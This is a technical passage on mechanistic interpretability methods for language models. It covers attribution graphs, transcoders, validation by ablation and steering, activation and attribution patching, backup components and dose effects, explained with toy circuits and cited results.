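Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the method to cover part of this gap. An attention head scores each earlier position by combining the vector at the current position, called the query, with the vector at the earlier position, called the key. Since each vector is roughly a sum of features, the score divides into contributions from pairs of features:

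contribution of a pair = query feature's activation × key feature's activation × the head's weight for that pair

Terms for biases and reconstruction errors make up the rest of the score. Kamath and colleagues also calculate how much of each edge every attention head carried, so they know which heads' scores to examine.

They applied this to a pair of prompts. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow, and "No" when "yellow" is changed to "red". A feature for plausible properties was active only on the yellow prompt, and one for discordant statements only on the red prompt. An ordinary comparison would have found both features. But both received strong input from features on the word "banana", and the differences between those inputs didn't explain why each feature was active on only one prompt.

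One set of heads, which the researchers call concordance heads, carried the edge on the yellow prompt, and a different set, the discordance heads, carried it on the red prompt. Pairs of "yellow" and "banana" features raised the concordance heads' scores and lowered the discordance heads' scores, and pairs of "red" and "banana" features did the opposite. The researchers then strengthened a "red" feature and weakened a "yellow" one on the yellow prompt, only in these heads' queries. This shifted the heads' attention and changed the answer to "No".

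A list of features active on only one prompt would leave out "banana", although all of these pairs depend on it. The extension shows that dependence, but it still misses inactive features. If either feature in a pair is inactive, the pair contributes zero, so the calculation doesn't list a feature that would have drawn the model's attention elsewhere if it had fired.

It also explains scores but not the final attention pattern, in which each position's share depends on the other positions' scores too. Suppose a head gives two positions a score of 2 each, so that each gets half of its attention. If the second position's score rises to 4 on another prompt, the first position's share falls to 12 per cent, although its own score and every pair that contributes to it are unchanged. To explain the fall, the researcher has to examine the second position. Kamath and colleagues have the scores for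 every position, but no automatic way to pick out the important inhibitory effects.

The extension makes comparisons harder in one respect. There are too many routes through attention heads between distant layers to calculate each head's share, so Kamath and colleagues use sparse autoencoders at every layer instead of transcoders. This makes the steps through the MLPs nonlinear, and Kamath and colleagues warn that the attributions may be highly specific to one prompt. More of the difference between two edges could therefore come from changed weights.

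Error nodes also remain an obstacle. On a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, Kamath and colleagues found that the model attended to the right option because "correct answer" features were active on it. Moving those features to another option changed the model's answer. When they tried to find out how the model had identified 1945 as correct, error nodes hid the inputs from the other tokens.

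## Tests of whether the graphs match what the model does

The local replacement model matches the original model exactly on the prompt it was built for because its error nodes absorb whatever the transcoders fail to capture, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out. The match therefore isn't evidence that the two models work in the same way. To test a graph, researchers have to change something inside the original model and check whether the effects match those the graph predicts.

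*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) compares the replacement model to a model organism, such as a mouse that stands in for a human in medical research. Researchers find features in the replacement model, then test the effect of changing them in the original model. If they replace the Texas features with California ones and the original model answers "Sacramento", the result supports the graph, because a replacement model that misrepresented the computation would tend to predict effects that don't appear.

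### Removing every feature in turn

Ameisen and colleagues ablated each feature individually on 20 prompts and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. They compared three predictors of the change: the feature's activation, its direct edge to the output, and its influence, which counts every path through the graph. Influence predicted the change best and activation worst, so researchers who rank the differences between graphs by activation alone are using the weakest of the three predictors.

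They also tested how features affect one another by ablating each feature over a short range of layers, starting at its own, and measuring how much the activations of later features changed. The Spearman correlation between these changes and the graph's influence scores was 0.72, where 1 means the two rankings agree perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated. Few pairs of features had a high influence score but no measured effect, or the reverse. The original model could have compensated for the ablations by activating features that had been inactive, but it evidently didn't do this often enough to weaken the correlation much.

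The 0.72 provides little evidence about suppression, however. Influence has no sign, so Ameisen and colleagues used the absolute size of each change. If a graph showed one feature suppressing another that it in fact promoted, that would still count as agreement. They also divided each change by the target's original activation, which is zero for a silent feature, so the calculation can't include silent targets. The result supports the connections between active features, but not the connection from a suppressor to the feature it silences.

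Errors that are acceptable in one graph can also be as large as the difference between two graphs. Suppose a feature's edge is 6 on prompt A and 4 on prompt B, and each figure could be off by 1. The true difference could then be anything from 0 to 4. The errors may partly cancel if the same flaw affects both graphs. A feature that doesn't fire on prompt B has an edge of exactly zero there, so only the error on prompt A matters.

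*Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (Wagle, Uddin and colleagues, 2026) compared 30 prompt pairs. The number of suppressed features didn't predict the outcome, and ablating the top three newly active features changed none of four cases, though the sample is too small to rule out a real relationship.

### Making the same change in both models

In another test, Ameisen and colleagues made the same small change to their 18-layer research model and to its local replacement model, with attention frozen in both, and compared how the internal vectors shifted in each. One layer later, the two shifts had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. The normalised squared error was about 0.4.

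Most of that error comes from the direction. If a predicted movement has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the real one, rescaling it to the best possible length still leaves 1 − 0.8² = 0.36 of the squared movement unexplained. Over later layers, the predicted direction got gradually worse and the predicted size became badly wrong. Ameisen and colleagues suspect the cause is the replacement model's frozen normalisation denominators, which prevent it from rescaling its vectors as they change, as the original model does. Larger dictionaries did slightly worse than smaller ones, and dictionaries with a separate transcoder for each layer gave broadly similar results.

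Claims about a suppressor that acts on a feature one or two layers later are therefore better supported than claims about an early feature whose effect on the answer passes through many layers. The results also justify building a separate graph for each prompt, since changing a name alters many features at once.

### Effects that are almost certain to appear

Confirming a direct effect between two features is weak evidence that the graph matches what the model does. With attention frozen, a feature's output reaches a later feature through fixed weights, so changing the first shifts the second's score by roughly the amount the edge predicts. Ameisen and colleagues write that direct effects are "nearly forced to be confirmed", and they are guaranteed if the intervention ends at the layer where the second feature reads its input. Indirect effects are a better test. If A excites B, B excites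 C and C promotes a word, then inhibiting A will almost certainly inhibit B, but its effects on C and the word could differ from what the graph predicts.

In the toy circuit for known names, removing K raises the score of C, the "can't answer" feature, from −2 to 4. This follows from the edge between K and C, so it isn't evidence that the model answered because C was inactive. The researcher also has to show that the model declines once C fires. The evidence for this was weak in the Michael Jordan case, where inhibiting the "known answer" features produced an occasional odd word instead of an apology.

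Ameisen and colleagues tested an attribution graph for 36 + 59, in which one path works out the last digit of the sum while others estimate its size. When they suppressed the features for the 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. When they suppressed the features for the 9, it answered 91. Both times only the last digit changed, as the graph predicted. The 8 is the last digit of 9 + 9, but the same explanation doesn't account for the 1, because 6 + 6 ends in 2.

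Ameisen and colleagues call their validation very coarse. They usually perturbed a whole supernode, checked only the direction of the effects, and tried several layers before using the one with the largest effect. Trying several layers gives an irrelevant feature more chances to look important, so anyone testing a list of differences this way should run the same search on features that aren't on the list.

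They also chose not to measure how much of the model's behaviour their simplified diagrams explain, because the diagrams leave out necessary but uninteresting parts. In related work, Marks and colleagues (2025) built circuits from sparse autoencoder features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports that the small circuits they interpreted had a faithfulness of 0.21, on a scale where the full model scores 1. If the diagrams being compared explain as little of the model's behaviour, much of the difference between the prompts could lie in parts nobody examined.

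### Pushing harder than the model does

Interventions often have to set features to activations that the model doesn't produce by itself. In a graph for an acronym, Ameisen and colleagues flipped the sign of the activations in the group of features that promotes A as the second letter, and the output barely changed. Multiplying the activations by −5 did have an effect. To turn on inactive features, they often used activations well above the features' usual range. They suspect that the features play the roles shown in the graph, but that the interventions capture those roles incompletely.

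The need to switch features on at more than their usual strength matters most when looking for missing features. Calling a feature missing implies that the model would have answered differently if the feature had fired as it usually does. The direct test is to switch the feature on at its usual strength. If the answer changes only at several times that strength, the test has not confirmed the claim.

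Suppose that in the toy circuit, the sports answer leads the apology by 5 points with the known name, and each unit of C's activation adds 0.5 points to the apology. C's activation is 4 with the invented name. Switching C on at 4 with the known name adds 2 points, so the sports answer still leads by 3. At 12, C adds 6 points and the model apologises. The run at 12 shows that C pushes the model toward an apology, but C being off accounts for only 2 points of the 5-point lead.

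Other features that normally fire alongside C could supply the rest. If so, switching them all on with C at their usual strengths should change the answer. The dictionary might also have captured only part of the concept, or C might be a minor influence. A single run at 12 can't distinguish between these explanations. A more informative test starts from the feature's activation on the other prompt, raises it in steps, and reports the lowest multiple that changes the answer. A multiple of 1 supports the claim about the missing feature, but a multiple of 3 shows only the direction of the feature's effect.

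Very strong interventions can also disrupt the model, because they produce internal vectors unlike any it normally has. This weakens the evidence from several successful experiments in earlier sections, including the known-name experiments and Birardi and Paulo's entity swaps, which both relied on such interventions.

### A computation researchers already understood

Another test is to apply the graphs to a computation that researchers have already worked out by other means. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* does this for GPT-2 Small, an early 12-layer language model. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", the model tends to name a later year. In 2023, Michael Hanna, Ollie Liu and Alexandre Variengien traced this behaviour to a set of MLP neurons that promote years after the starting year and suppress years before it. *Transcoders Find Interpretable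 LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) also studied the circuit, using transcoders, before Goodfire's replication.

Goodfire, an interpretability company, trained a CLT with 589,824 features and a token accuracy of 59 per cent. Its researchers built a graph for the 1711 prompt and selected the features with the strongest edges to the ten most likely outputs. They then varied the starting year across about 100 prompts and calculated which years each feature promoted.

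The graph did contain features that promote larger numbers, but these were messier than the known neurons. The feature with the strongest edge to "18" mostly promoted years above 60, whatever the starting year, so it could favour 62 after 1790. One feature contributed only when the starting year was 1711, and another only for years from 1706 to 1714. A fairly influential feature promoted small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires.

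Comparing the 1711 prompt with one about 1720 would show both narrow features as active only for 1711. A researcher might conclude that the model handles the two dates differently, even though the earlier study found one set of neurons that compares years in general. Goodfire reports no ablations or steering, so it's unclear whether the narrow features divide up the neurons' work or represent a method the model doesn't use. Goodfire suggests that choosing features from several prompts might remove some distractors.

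### Steps that a dictionary can skip

Goodfire's dictionary had too many features for one computation, but a dictionary can also lack a feature for a step the model carries out. Ameisen and colleagues noticed a possible case on their prompt about Copenhagen and Denmark. When they used a separate transcoder for each layer, Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and the two concepts then reinforced each other over later layers. This loop does not appear in the graph from the cross-layer transcoder (CLT). They acknowledge that if the loop exists in the original model, the CLT misrepresents how the model works.

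*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* argues that training rewards this kind of omission. The researchers built a small network by hand to compute

(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

where XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. The first layer works out both XORs, and a single neuron in the second layer combines them. They then trained a CLT on the network. It reproduced both layers perfectly, but none of its second-layer features ever fired. Its first-layer features wrote the second layer's output directly, as a lookup table for the 16 possible inputs. In the real network, ablating the second-layer neuron destroys the answer. Separate transcoders for each layer recovered both steps.

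The incentive comes from the same tanh penalty that encourages feature absorption. The penalty depends on the length of a feature's output vector, which in a CLT joins together what the feature writes to every layer. With c = 1 and an activation of 2, as in the New York example, the costs are:

- A feature that writes a vector of length 1 to one layer costs tanh(2) = 0.96.
- If it also writes a vector of length 1 to a second layer, the joint length is √2 and the cost is tanh(2.83) = 0.99.
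- Leaving the second layer to a separate feature costs another 0.96, for a total of 1.93.

The extra output adds only 0.03 to the penalty, so the CLT saves almost a whole feature by skipping the intermediate step.

The researchers found signs of the same tendency in real models. In a CLT they trained for GPT-2 Small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while jointly trained per-layer transcoders had similar numbers across layers. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all of the CLT's positive contributions to the top output came from the first two layers, whereas those of the per-layer transcoders built up steadily across layers. The two Gemma dictionaries had different origins, so differences in training could explain part of that contrast. The calculation also left out negative edges, so it doesn't show where suppression comes from.

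Their most detailed example is a standard software licence, in which Gemma predicts "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". The per-layer graph contained features that respond to lists of present-tense verbs. These fired on 11 of 20 new prompts with such lists and on none of 20 controls. Inhibiting them changed "sell" to "selling" in the real licence and shifted the output toward other "-ing" forms, such as "publishing" and "printing", in a licence the researchers made up. The researchers found no counterpart to these features in the CLT's graph, which made the prediction look like pure memorisation.

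A feature can therefore be missing from the graph but present in the model. If a researcher compared the licence with a version that used other verb forms, the per-layer graphs would probably show the present-tense features switching off, but the CLT graphs might not.

Skipping a step could also hide disinhibition. In the toy circuit, a dictionary could leave out C and learn an early feature that fires on dialogues with unfamiliar names and promotes the apology directly. Comparing the graphs would reveal that feature, but the apology would seem to come from ordinary promotion instead of the release of a suppressed default. This doesn't always happen, since the CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku did learn "can't answer" features.

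One reader of an online version of the work pointed out that a single layer can compute the toy function exactly, and asked whether it matters that the CLT uses one layer. Another said that unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs, and suggested testing the toy model on inputs outside the original 16. Georg Lange, one of the researchers, liked the idea but replied that two circuits can agree on unfamiliar inputs and still work differently, just as repeated addition and the method taught in school both multiply numbers correctly. Lange's point matters more for comparing graphs, because researchers compare them to find out which internal step was missing, and that step can differ between two circuits with identical outputs.

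The reader who raised the single-layer objection also thought the licence example might show only that the CLT had missed one feature. The researchers answered that the penalty makes such omissions likely, but the evidence for this is mixed. They had proposed penalising a feature separately for each layer it writes to. A reader who tried this with CLTs for another model, Qwen 3, saw little change in how active features were spread across layers. If the main cause were that writing to extra layers adds little penalty, the features should have spread more evenly. The researchers also acknowledge that a lookup table is unusually easy with 16 inputs, and that the per-layer transcoders might have invented the intermediate step in Gemma. The steering results make an invented step less likely, because the features also affected text the model couldn't have memorised. The work proves that a CLT can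 skip a real step, but not that this happens often in large models.

The usual measures of graph quality don't show whether a graph has skipped a step that the model takes. Skipping a real step can even raise the replacement score, because a path with fewer steps has fewer chances to pass through an error node. On a prompt about patent examiners, Ameisen and colleagues' cross-layer transcoder (CLT) had a replacement score of 0.61, compared with 0.37 for per-layer transcoders.

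### Silent features on memorised inputs

Repeating a comparison with per-layer transcoders would help catch skipped steps, but these transcoders can also misrepresent the model. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, which he describes as a very preliminary note, Olah (2025) trained a transcoder on a network that outputs the absolute value of each input. Most of the training examples were random, but about 5 per cent were the same vector, with a 1 in each of the first three positions and zeros elsewhere.

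The transcoder learned a feature for that particular vector, and the three features that should have handled its non-zero positions shifted so that they no longer fired on it. The original network treats the vector like any other input. If a researcher compared the vector with a random input that had positive values in the same positions, those three features could appear to be missing for the vector, although the network had done the same computation both times.

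Memorising the vector lowers the sparsity penalty because it lets one feature replace three. Olah found that memorisation increased with the amount of repetition and the strength of the penalty. In real text, licences and famous quotations are probably the riskiest inputs. Comparing a well-known sentence with a newly written one could therefore produce false absences, so writing both prompts from scratch would be safer.

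Olah also tested a possible remedy based on the Jacobian, a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. In the original network, each output responds only to its own input, but the memorising feature makes all three outputs respond to all three inputs. Penalising differences between the transcoder's Jacobian and the original network's removed the memorising feature, although the ordinary features remained slightly distorted. Olah doesn't expect a perfect match to be desirable in real models, because each neuron represents several concepts, which blurs the Jacobian.

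Researchers can also build graphs from the model's own neurons, as *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) does. A graph that keeps all the neurons has a replacement score of 1.0. With only 10 to 100 active units, the practical range, one public family of transcoders scored higher than equally sparse neurons, but another type of transcoder did not. Neurons are usually harder to interpret than transcoder features, but they are part of the original model, so a difference between two prompts that also appears in the neuron graphs is unlikely to have been created by the transcoder.

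## Patching between prompts, and how it compares with comparing graphs

Activation patching starts from two related prompts, as a graph comparison does, but it changes values inside the original model. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in":

1. Run the model on the Louvre prompt and save its internal values.
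2. Run it on the Colosseum prompt, but overwrite one set of values, such as the output of one MLP layer, with the saved ones.
3. Measure how the scores for "Rome" and "Paris" change.
4. Repeat for each set of values of interest.

If overwriting one MLP's output moves the model's answer from "Rome" toward "Paris", that output carries information about the landmark. If the second prompt were an Italian translation of the first, the same steps would locate information about language. Like graph comparison, patching can't find what the prompts have in common, because overwriting a value that is the same on both prompts changes nothing.

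### Restoring an answer and breaking it

Suppose the model gives the answer of interest on prompt A but not on prompt B. A researcher can insert values from A into a run on B. Heimersheim and Nanda call this denoising, and if the answer returns, the inserted values are enough to restore it. They call the reverse noising, where the researcher inserts values from B into a run on A. If the answer disappears, it depends on the values that were replaced.

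The two tests can disagree. In a made-up example from Heimersheim and Nanda, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron combines the two words and promotes "Prize". Prompt B consists of random words.

| Patched part | Inserted into the random-word run | Overwritten in the "Nobel Peace" run |
|---|---|---|
| Attention head | "Prize" doesn't return | "Prize" disappears |
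| Embedding of "Peace" | "Prize" doesn't return | "Prize" disappears |
| Neuron | "Prize" returns | "Prize" disappears |

The neuron needs both words, so restoring one has no effect, while removing one breaks the answer. When either of two parts is enough, as with the two strong suppressors in the toy circuit, restoring one has an effect and removing one does not.

Restoring the neuron works because its saved value already reflects both words. A successful insertion late in the model therefore doesn't show where the difference between the prompts arose. Researchers can find out with path patching, which lets a change in one component reach only one later component. This is the closest patching comes to an edge in an attribution graph.

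*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses the differences between noising and denoising results to classify connections as AND, where a component needs all its inputs; OR, where any one is enough; or ADDER, where each input contributes separately. Noising finds all the inputs to AND and ADDER connections, and denoising finds all the inputs to OR and ADDER connections. An input that only noising finds therefore belongs to an AND, and one that only denoising finds belongs to an OR. This works only if the two tests are about equally sensitive. Otherwise, a weak ADDER input could be found by only one test and misclassified.

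### Supplying a silent feature's value

Patching can test a feature that was silent on one prompt by using its activation from the other. In the toy circuit, the "can't answer" feature C is silent with the known name and has an activation of 4 with the invented one. To patch C, the researcher runs the model on the known name and adds 4 times C's output vector to the model's own values. The rest of the model, including its attention patterns, then responds as it normally would.

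In the earlier example, where each unit of C added 0.5 points to the apology, this wasn't enough to change the answer. In the reverse test, the researcher sets C to zero in the invented-name run. If the model then names a sport, its apology depended on C.

The drawback of patching each feature node separately is that it takes one run per node, and even two short prompts can have thousands of nodes.

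### Estimating thousands of patches at once

Attribution patching replaces those runs with an estimate. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, apply it to features from sparse autoencoders. They want each feature's indirect effect, which is the result of patching that feature alone:

indirect effect = m(clean run with a set to a_patch) − m(clean run)

Here a is the feature's activation, a_patch is its value on the other prompt, and m is a measure of the answer. If the clean prompt is "The teacher" and the other is "The teachers", m could be the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". The estimate is

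estimated effect = (a_patch − a_clean) × gradient of m with respect to a

where the gradient is the rate at which m changes as a moves away from its clean value. Two ordinary runs and one backward pass, the calculation that produces gradients, give an estimate for every feature at once.

If a feature doesn't fire on the clean prompt, a_clean is zero and the estimate is a_patch × gradient. The gradient measures how much m changes in response to a small movement along the feature's output vector, and it can be non-zero even when the feature isn't firing. For C, the estimated change in the apology's score is (4 − 0) × 0.5 = 2, whereas in an attribution graph for the known-name prompt, C contributes 0 × 0.5 = 0.

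The score requires a second prompt. When Marks and colleagues have only one, they estimate the effect of setting each feature to zero. For C, which is inactive on that prompt, the estimate is (0 − 0) × 0.5 = 0, so C is excluded again.

The estimate also assumes that the gradient stays constant between the two activations. It fails when a component is saturated, meaning that small changes to its input no longer change its output. Suppose the model's own neurons switch C off at a threshold, as in the toy circuit. K is the "known name" feature that suppresses C:

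| Patch | Run | Actual change in apology score | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|---|
| C from 0 to 4 | known name | +2 | +2 |
| K from 3 to 0 | known name | +2 | 0 |
| K from 0 to 3 | invented name | −2 | −3 |

With the known name, C's score is −2, far below its threshold of 1. Reducing K slightly leaves C inactive, so the gradient is zero and the estimate misses K completely. An estimate that starts from the invented name detects K but exaggerates its effect, because it ignores that C's activation can't fall below zero.

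Marks and colleagues also use integrated gradients, a slower estimate that averages the gradient at ten points between the two activations. For K on the known-name run, C would be active at five of the ten points, and the estimate would rise from 0 to 1.5. The remaining 0.5 comes from C's jump from 0 to 1 at the threshold, which no gradient captures.

How much this matters in real models is unclear. Marks and colleagues found the simple estimate accurate for most features but too low in the earliest layers, where averaging helped considerably. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared estimated and actual patching effects in two models that control robots. The two had a correlation of 0.946 in GR00T N1.7. In π0.5, the estimate predicted the largest positive effect for input changes involving directions, but the actual effect was negative. For the other types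 of change, it increasingly underestimated effects in later layers. Neither study isolated saturated components. Chen and colleagues analysed them in theory and concluded that gradient estimates miss every input to an OR when noising and every input to an AND when denoising. Their experimental results on a one-layer toy transformer were consistent with this.

### How much a small circuit explains

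Marks and colleagues tested their method on subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M, using four sentence types. They kept the highest-scoring nodes and set every other node to its average value. A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit does as well as the full model, and 0 means it does no better than a model with every node averaged. Fewer than 100 feature nodes explained most of the model's performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to explain half of it. Removing a few nodes from the feature circuits eliminated the model's performance.

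The comparison makes the features look somewhat better than they are. Their circuits also contain error nodes, each of which is a whole vector, and leaving out the errors in the residual stream severely reduced performance. The researchers measured faithfulness only from layer 2 onward, because early features often respond to particular words that the test sentences may not contain. These experiments did not test whether the silent features with high scores were important.

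The sentences in these tests had matching positions, so the researchers could average each feature's score at each position. For other text, they summed a feature's scores over all positions. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, found that summing scores can hide important connections, because a score of 100 at one position cancels a score of −100 at another. In GPT-2 Small, this cancellation changed 17.1 per cent of the connections ranked in the top 1 per cent, compared with 3.9 per cent when they changed only the sample of prompts. To avoid this, they mark spans with the same role, so that "war" in one prompt corresponds to "Black Plague" in another. A researcher comparing graphs could use the same spans to line up prompts of different lengths.

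### Exact patches don't always find the best circuit

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, compared several ways of finding circuits. One task uses sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which the model should complete with "Mary". The score averages how far the circuit's faithfulness is from 1 across a range of circuit sizes, so 0 is best. These are some of the results for methods that rank connections using values from a second prompt:

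| Method | Names, GPT-2 Small | Names, Qwen 2.5 | Multiple choice, Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random circuit | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Exact activation patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Integrated gradients over inputs | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.14 |
| Integrated gradients over activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

Integrated gradients over inputs did best on average across the benchmark. Surprisingly, exact patching did much worse than its approximations on Qwen. Mueller and colleagues suggest they may have given it too few examples because it was so slow. They also point out that patching connections one at a time may not predict the effect of changing many together. However, the gradient methods also score connections separately, so this can't be the whole explanation.

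A second part of the benchmark tested which units best capture a particular variable, such as whether a two-digit addition carries a one. For that variable in Llama 3.1 8B, swapping selected neurons' values between prompts had the expected effect 52 per cent of the time on average across layers, compared with 41 per cent for sparse autoencoder features. In the best layer, the figures were closer, at 64 and 60 per cent. Mueller and colleagues conclude that the features are no better than neurons for this purpose. This is a reason to doubt that a readable feature is always the right thing to patch, although they tested public autoencoders, not the transcoders behind most attribution graphs.

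Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, argue that earlier comparisons had underrated neurons. Those comparisons used the output of the whole MLP layer, in which many neurons' contributions have already mixed. Using the neurons' own activations made circuits about 100 times smaller in Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers closed most of the remaining gap with a different scoring rule, RelP:

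RelP score = (activation on this prompt − activation on the other) × gradient in a linearised model

The linearised model freezes attention patterns and normalisation, much as an attribution graph does, and also freezes the gate that controls how much each neuron passes on. Each MLP multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, so an ordinary gradient would count their product twice, and RelP halves the gradient to correct for this. On subject–verb agreement, RelP reached near-perfect faithfulness with about 200 neurons, using one backward pass instead of the ten that integrated gradients needed.

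In Arora and colleagues' results on Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, which cover only Llama 3.1, RelP and ordinary attribution patching both averaged 0.08, although they describe RelP as the best method. RelP is also weak at finding suppressors. When a neuron is switched off, RelP freezes its gate nearly closed, so whatever switched it off gets almost no credit through that neuron.

They also repeated the Dallas question without a dictionary. They traced 257 neurons, selected 23 by hand and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas" and "say Austin". Changing the activations of five of the groups changed the model's top answer. For this trace they used a single prompt and compared each activation with zero, so a neuron with an activation of zero would have received no score.

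### Components that make up for a patch

A patch can have little effect because other components compensate for it. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that ablating one attention layer could make another compensate for part of the loss. Heimersheim and Nanda put that compensation at about 70 per cent, so an important component would show only 30 per cent of its effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found compensation across many later layers in several models, and described it as imperfect and noisy.

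For example, three attention heads in GPT-2 Small help complete the sentence about Mary and John. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that the correct name's lead over the other name is originally 2.57, and removing all three heads changes it by only 0.28. Eight known backup heads make up for the loss. Removing the three heads and their backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

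Gong and colleagues look for backup heads by measuring the effect of ablating each head, first in the intact model and then after removing the main heads. They rank the heads by how much the effect grows. This ranking places a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94.1 per cent of the time, compared with 66.5 per cent for the best ranking based on the intact model. When they instead removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40 per cent, so the method depends on removing the right heads first.

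An earlier suggestion for finding a backup suppressor was to ablate the main one and record the activations again. Gong and colleagues' method goes further by testing whether each component matters after the ablation, not just whether it becomes active. The researcher still has to know the main suppressor first.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute the idea that backup components are inactive until an ablation. They argue that components which seem to compensate were already pushing against the answer in the intact model, and that the ablation only reduces this opposition. They tested four models on true and false statements that differed in only one detail. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the model's margin in favor of the right verdict. The researchers moved these neurons in steps from their value on one statement toward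 their value on the other, and measured how other components' contributions changed.

Of the 81 downstream components, 68 changed roughly in proportion to the change in the main neurons, 52 of them in the opposite direction. If a backup switched on only when it was needed, its contribution would stay flat and then rise. One Gemma neuron went from opposing the right verdict by 2.1 to supporting it by 3.9 as the change in the main neurons grew. Straight lines fitted to three of the steps also predicted the steps in between fairly well.

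The sample wasn't neutral, since Ahmad and colleagues chose components whose outputs promote or suppress words for truth and falsity. On the names task in GPT-2 Small, seven of the ten heads they could reach followed the pattern. Some backups probably oppose the answer all along, and others may well be dormant.

Comparing graphs can reveal a component that already opposes the answer. The component is active, so its negative contribution can appear in both graphs and change between them. A dormant backup appears in neither graph, so the comparison misses it. In Gong and colleagues' test, ranking by the intact model did better than chance but did not find the backups reliably.

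### Values the model doesn't normally produce

The effect of a patch also depends on the value the researcher inserts. Ahmad and colleagues put the possible values on one scale:

dose = 2 × (midpoint − inserted value) ÷ (value on the other prompt − value on this prompt)

The midpoint is halfway between the two prompts' values. A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, and a dose of −1 gives it its value on the other prompt. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 6 on this prompt and 10 on the other, and averages 7 over a large dataset:

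| Replacement | Inserted value | Dose |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 1 |
| Dataset average | 7 | 0.5 |
| Midpoint | 8 | 0 |
| Value from the other prompt | 10 | −1 |
| Zero | 0 | 4 |

Setting the neuron to zero moves it away from its value on the other prompt, so zeroing and patching could shift the answer in opposite directions. Ahmad and colleagues found that responses were roughly proportional to the dose only between −1 and 1, the range between the two prompts' natural values. Past −1, they levelled off.

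In Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, attribution patching on the names task in GPT-2 Small scored 0.03 with values from the other prompt and 0.28 with averages (lower is better). They evaluated every circuit with values from the other prompt, which gave the first method an advantage.

This problem is smaller for features that are active on only one prompt. If K is 3 with the known name and 0 with the invented one, setting K to zero on the known-name prompt is the same as patching in its value from the invented-name prompt. Replacing K with its average would still give a different result.

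Patching can create an unnatural combination of activations even when each value is natural. Patching C into the known-name run makes K and C fire together, which doesn't normally happen because K suppresses C. We may learn little about either prompt from the model's response to this combination. Any test that switches on a suppressed feature while leaving its suppressor active has this problem. Silencing K and letting C activate as a result avoids it, but the test then no longer separates C's effects from K's other effects.

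Patching a single direction can also have an effect that patching the whole vector doesn't. Suppose two prompts' internal vectors differ by 2 along a direction p, which no later layer uses, and are equal along a perpendicular direction q, which later layers do use. Patching the whole vector adds 2 along p and has no effect on the answer. But if a feature reads and writes along a direction halfway between p and q, patching that feature adds 1 along p and 1 along q. The answer may then change because of q, even though the prompts don't differ along q.

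This arithmetic doesn't show how often learned features point in such directions. But if patching one feature has a larger effect than patching the entire vector that contains it, the researcher should suspect that something like this has happened. The larger effect isn't proof, because opposing features within the vector could also produce it.

### Which method suits which task

Recording activations on both prompts is the least demanding way to find candidate features without a hypothesis. It lists every feature that switched on or off, and it doesn't require a measure of the answer. Attribution patching requires a measure, such as how much the model favors an apology over the name of a sport, but it ranks the features by their likely effect. It is probably the better place to start when the two possible answers are clear. The unranked list is more useful to a researcher who doesn't know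 what else the model might have said.

Attribution graphs are most useful at the next step, when the researcher knows which feature was silent and wants to know why. The edges into C add up to its score even when that score is far below the threshold, so the graph shows K's effect despite saturation. A gradient taken through the silent feature, by contrast, gives K an attribution of zero. Patching K would reveal its effect, but the researcher would first have to pick K to test.

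A researcher needs activation patching to show that a feature mattered. Patching sets the feature's activation in the original model to the value it has on the other prompt, and shows whether the answer changes. Doing this in both directions shows whether the feature can produce the answer and whether the answer needs it, neither of which a difference between two graphs can establish.

For joint causes, comparing graphs and patching work best together. The researcher can use the graph to choose a group of suppressors and then patch the whole group at once. If a dormant backup might be involved, the researcher should remove the group and search again.

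Patching is most clearly better than comparing graphs when the dictionary or the frozen attention leaves something out. To find out why the model attended to the earlier "Sally" in the Aunt Sally prompt, a researcher can patch the values that determine where the model attends and let it recompute its attention. Patching a whole internal vector also carries over the error, which is the part the dictionary failed to reconstruct. If patching the whole vector changes the answer but patching all of its features doesn't, whatever changed the answer is probably in the error.

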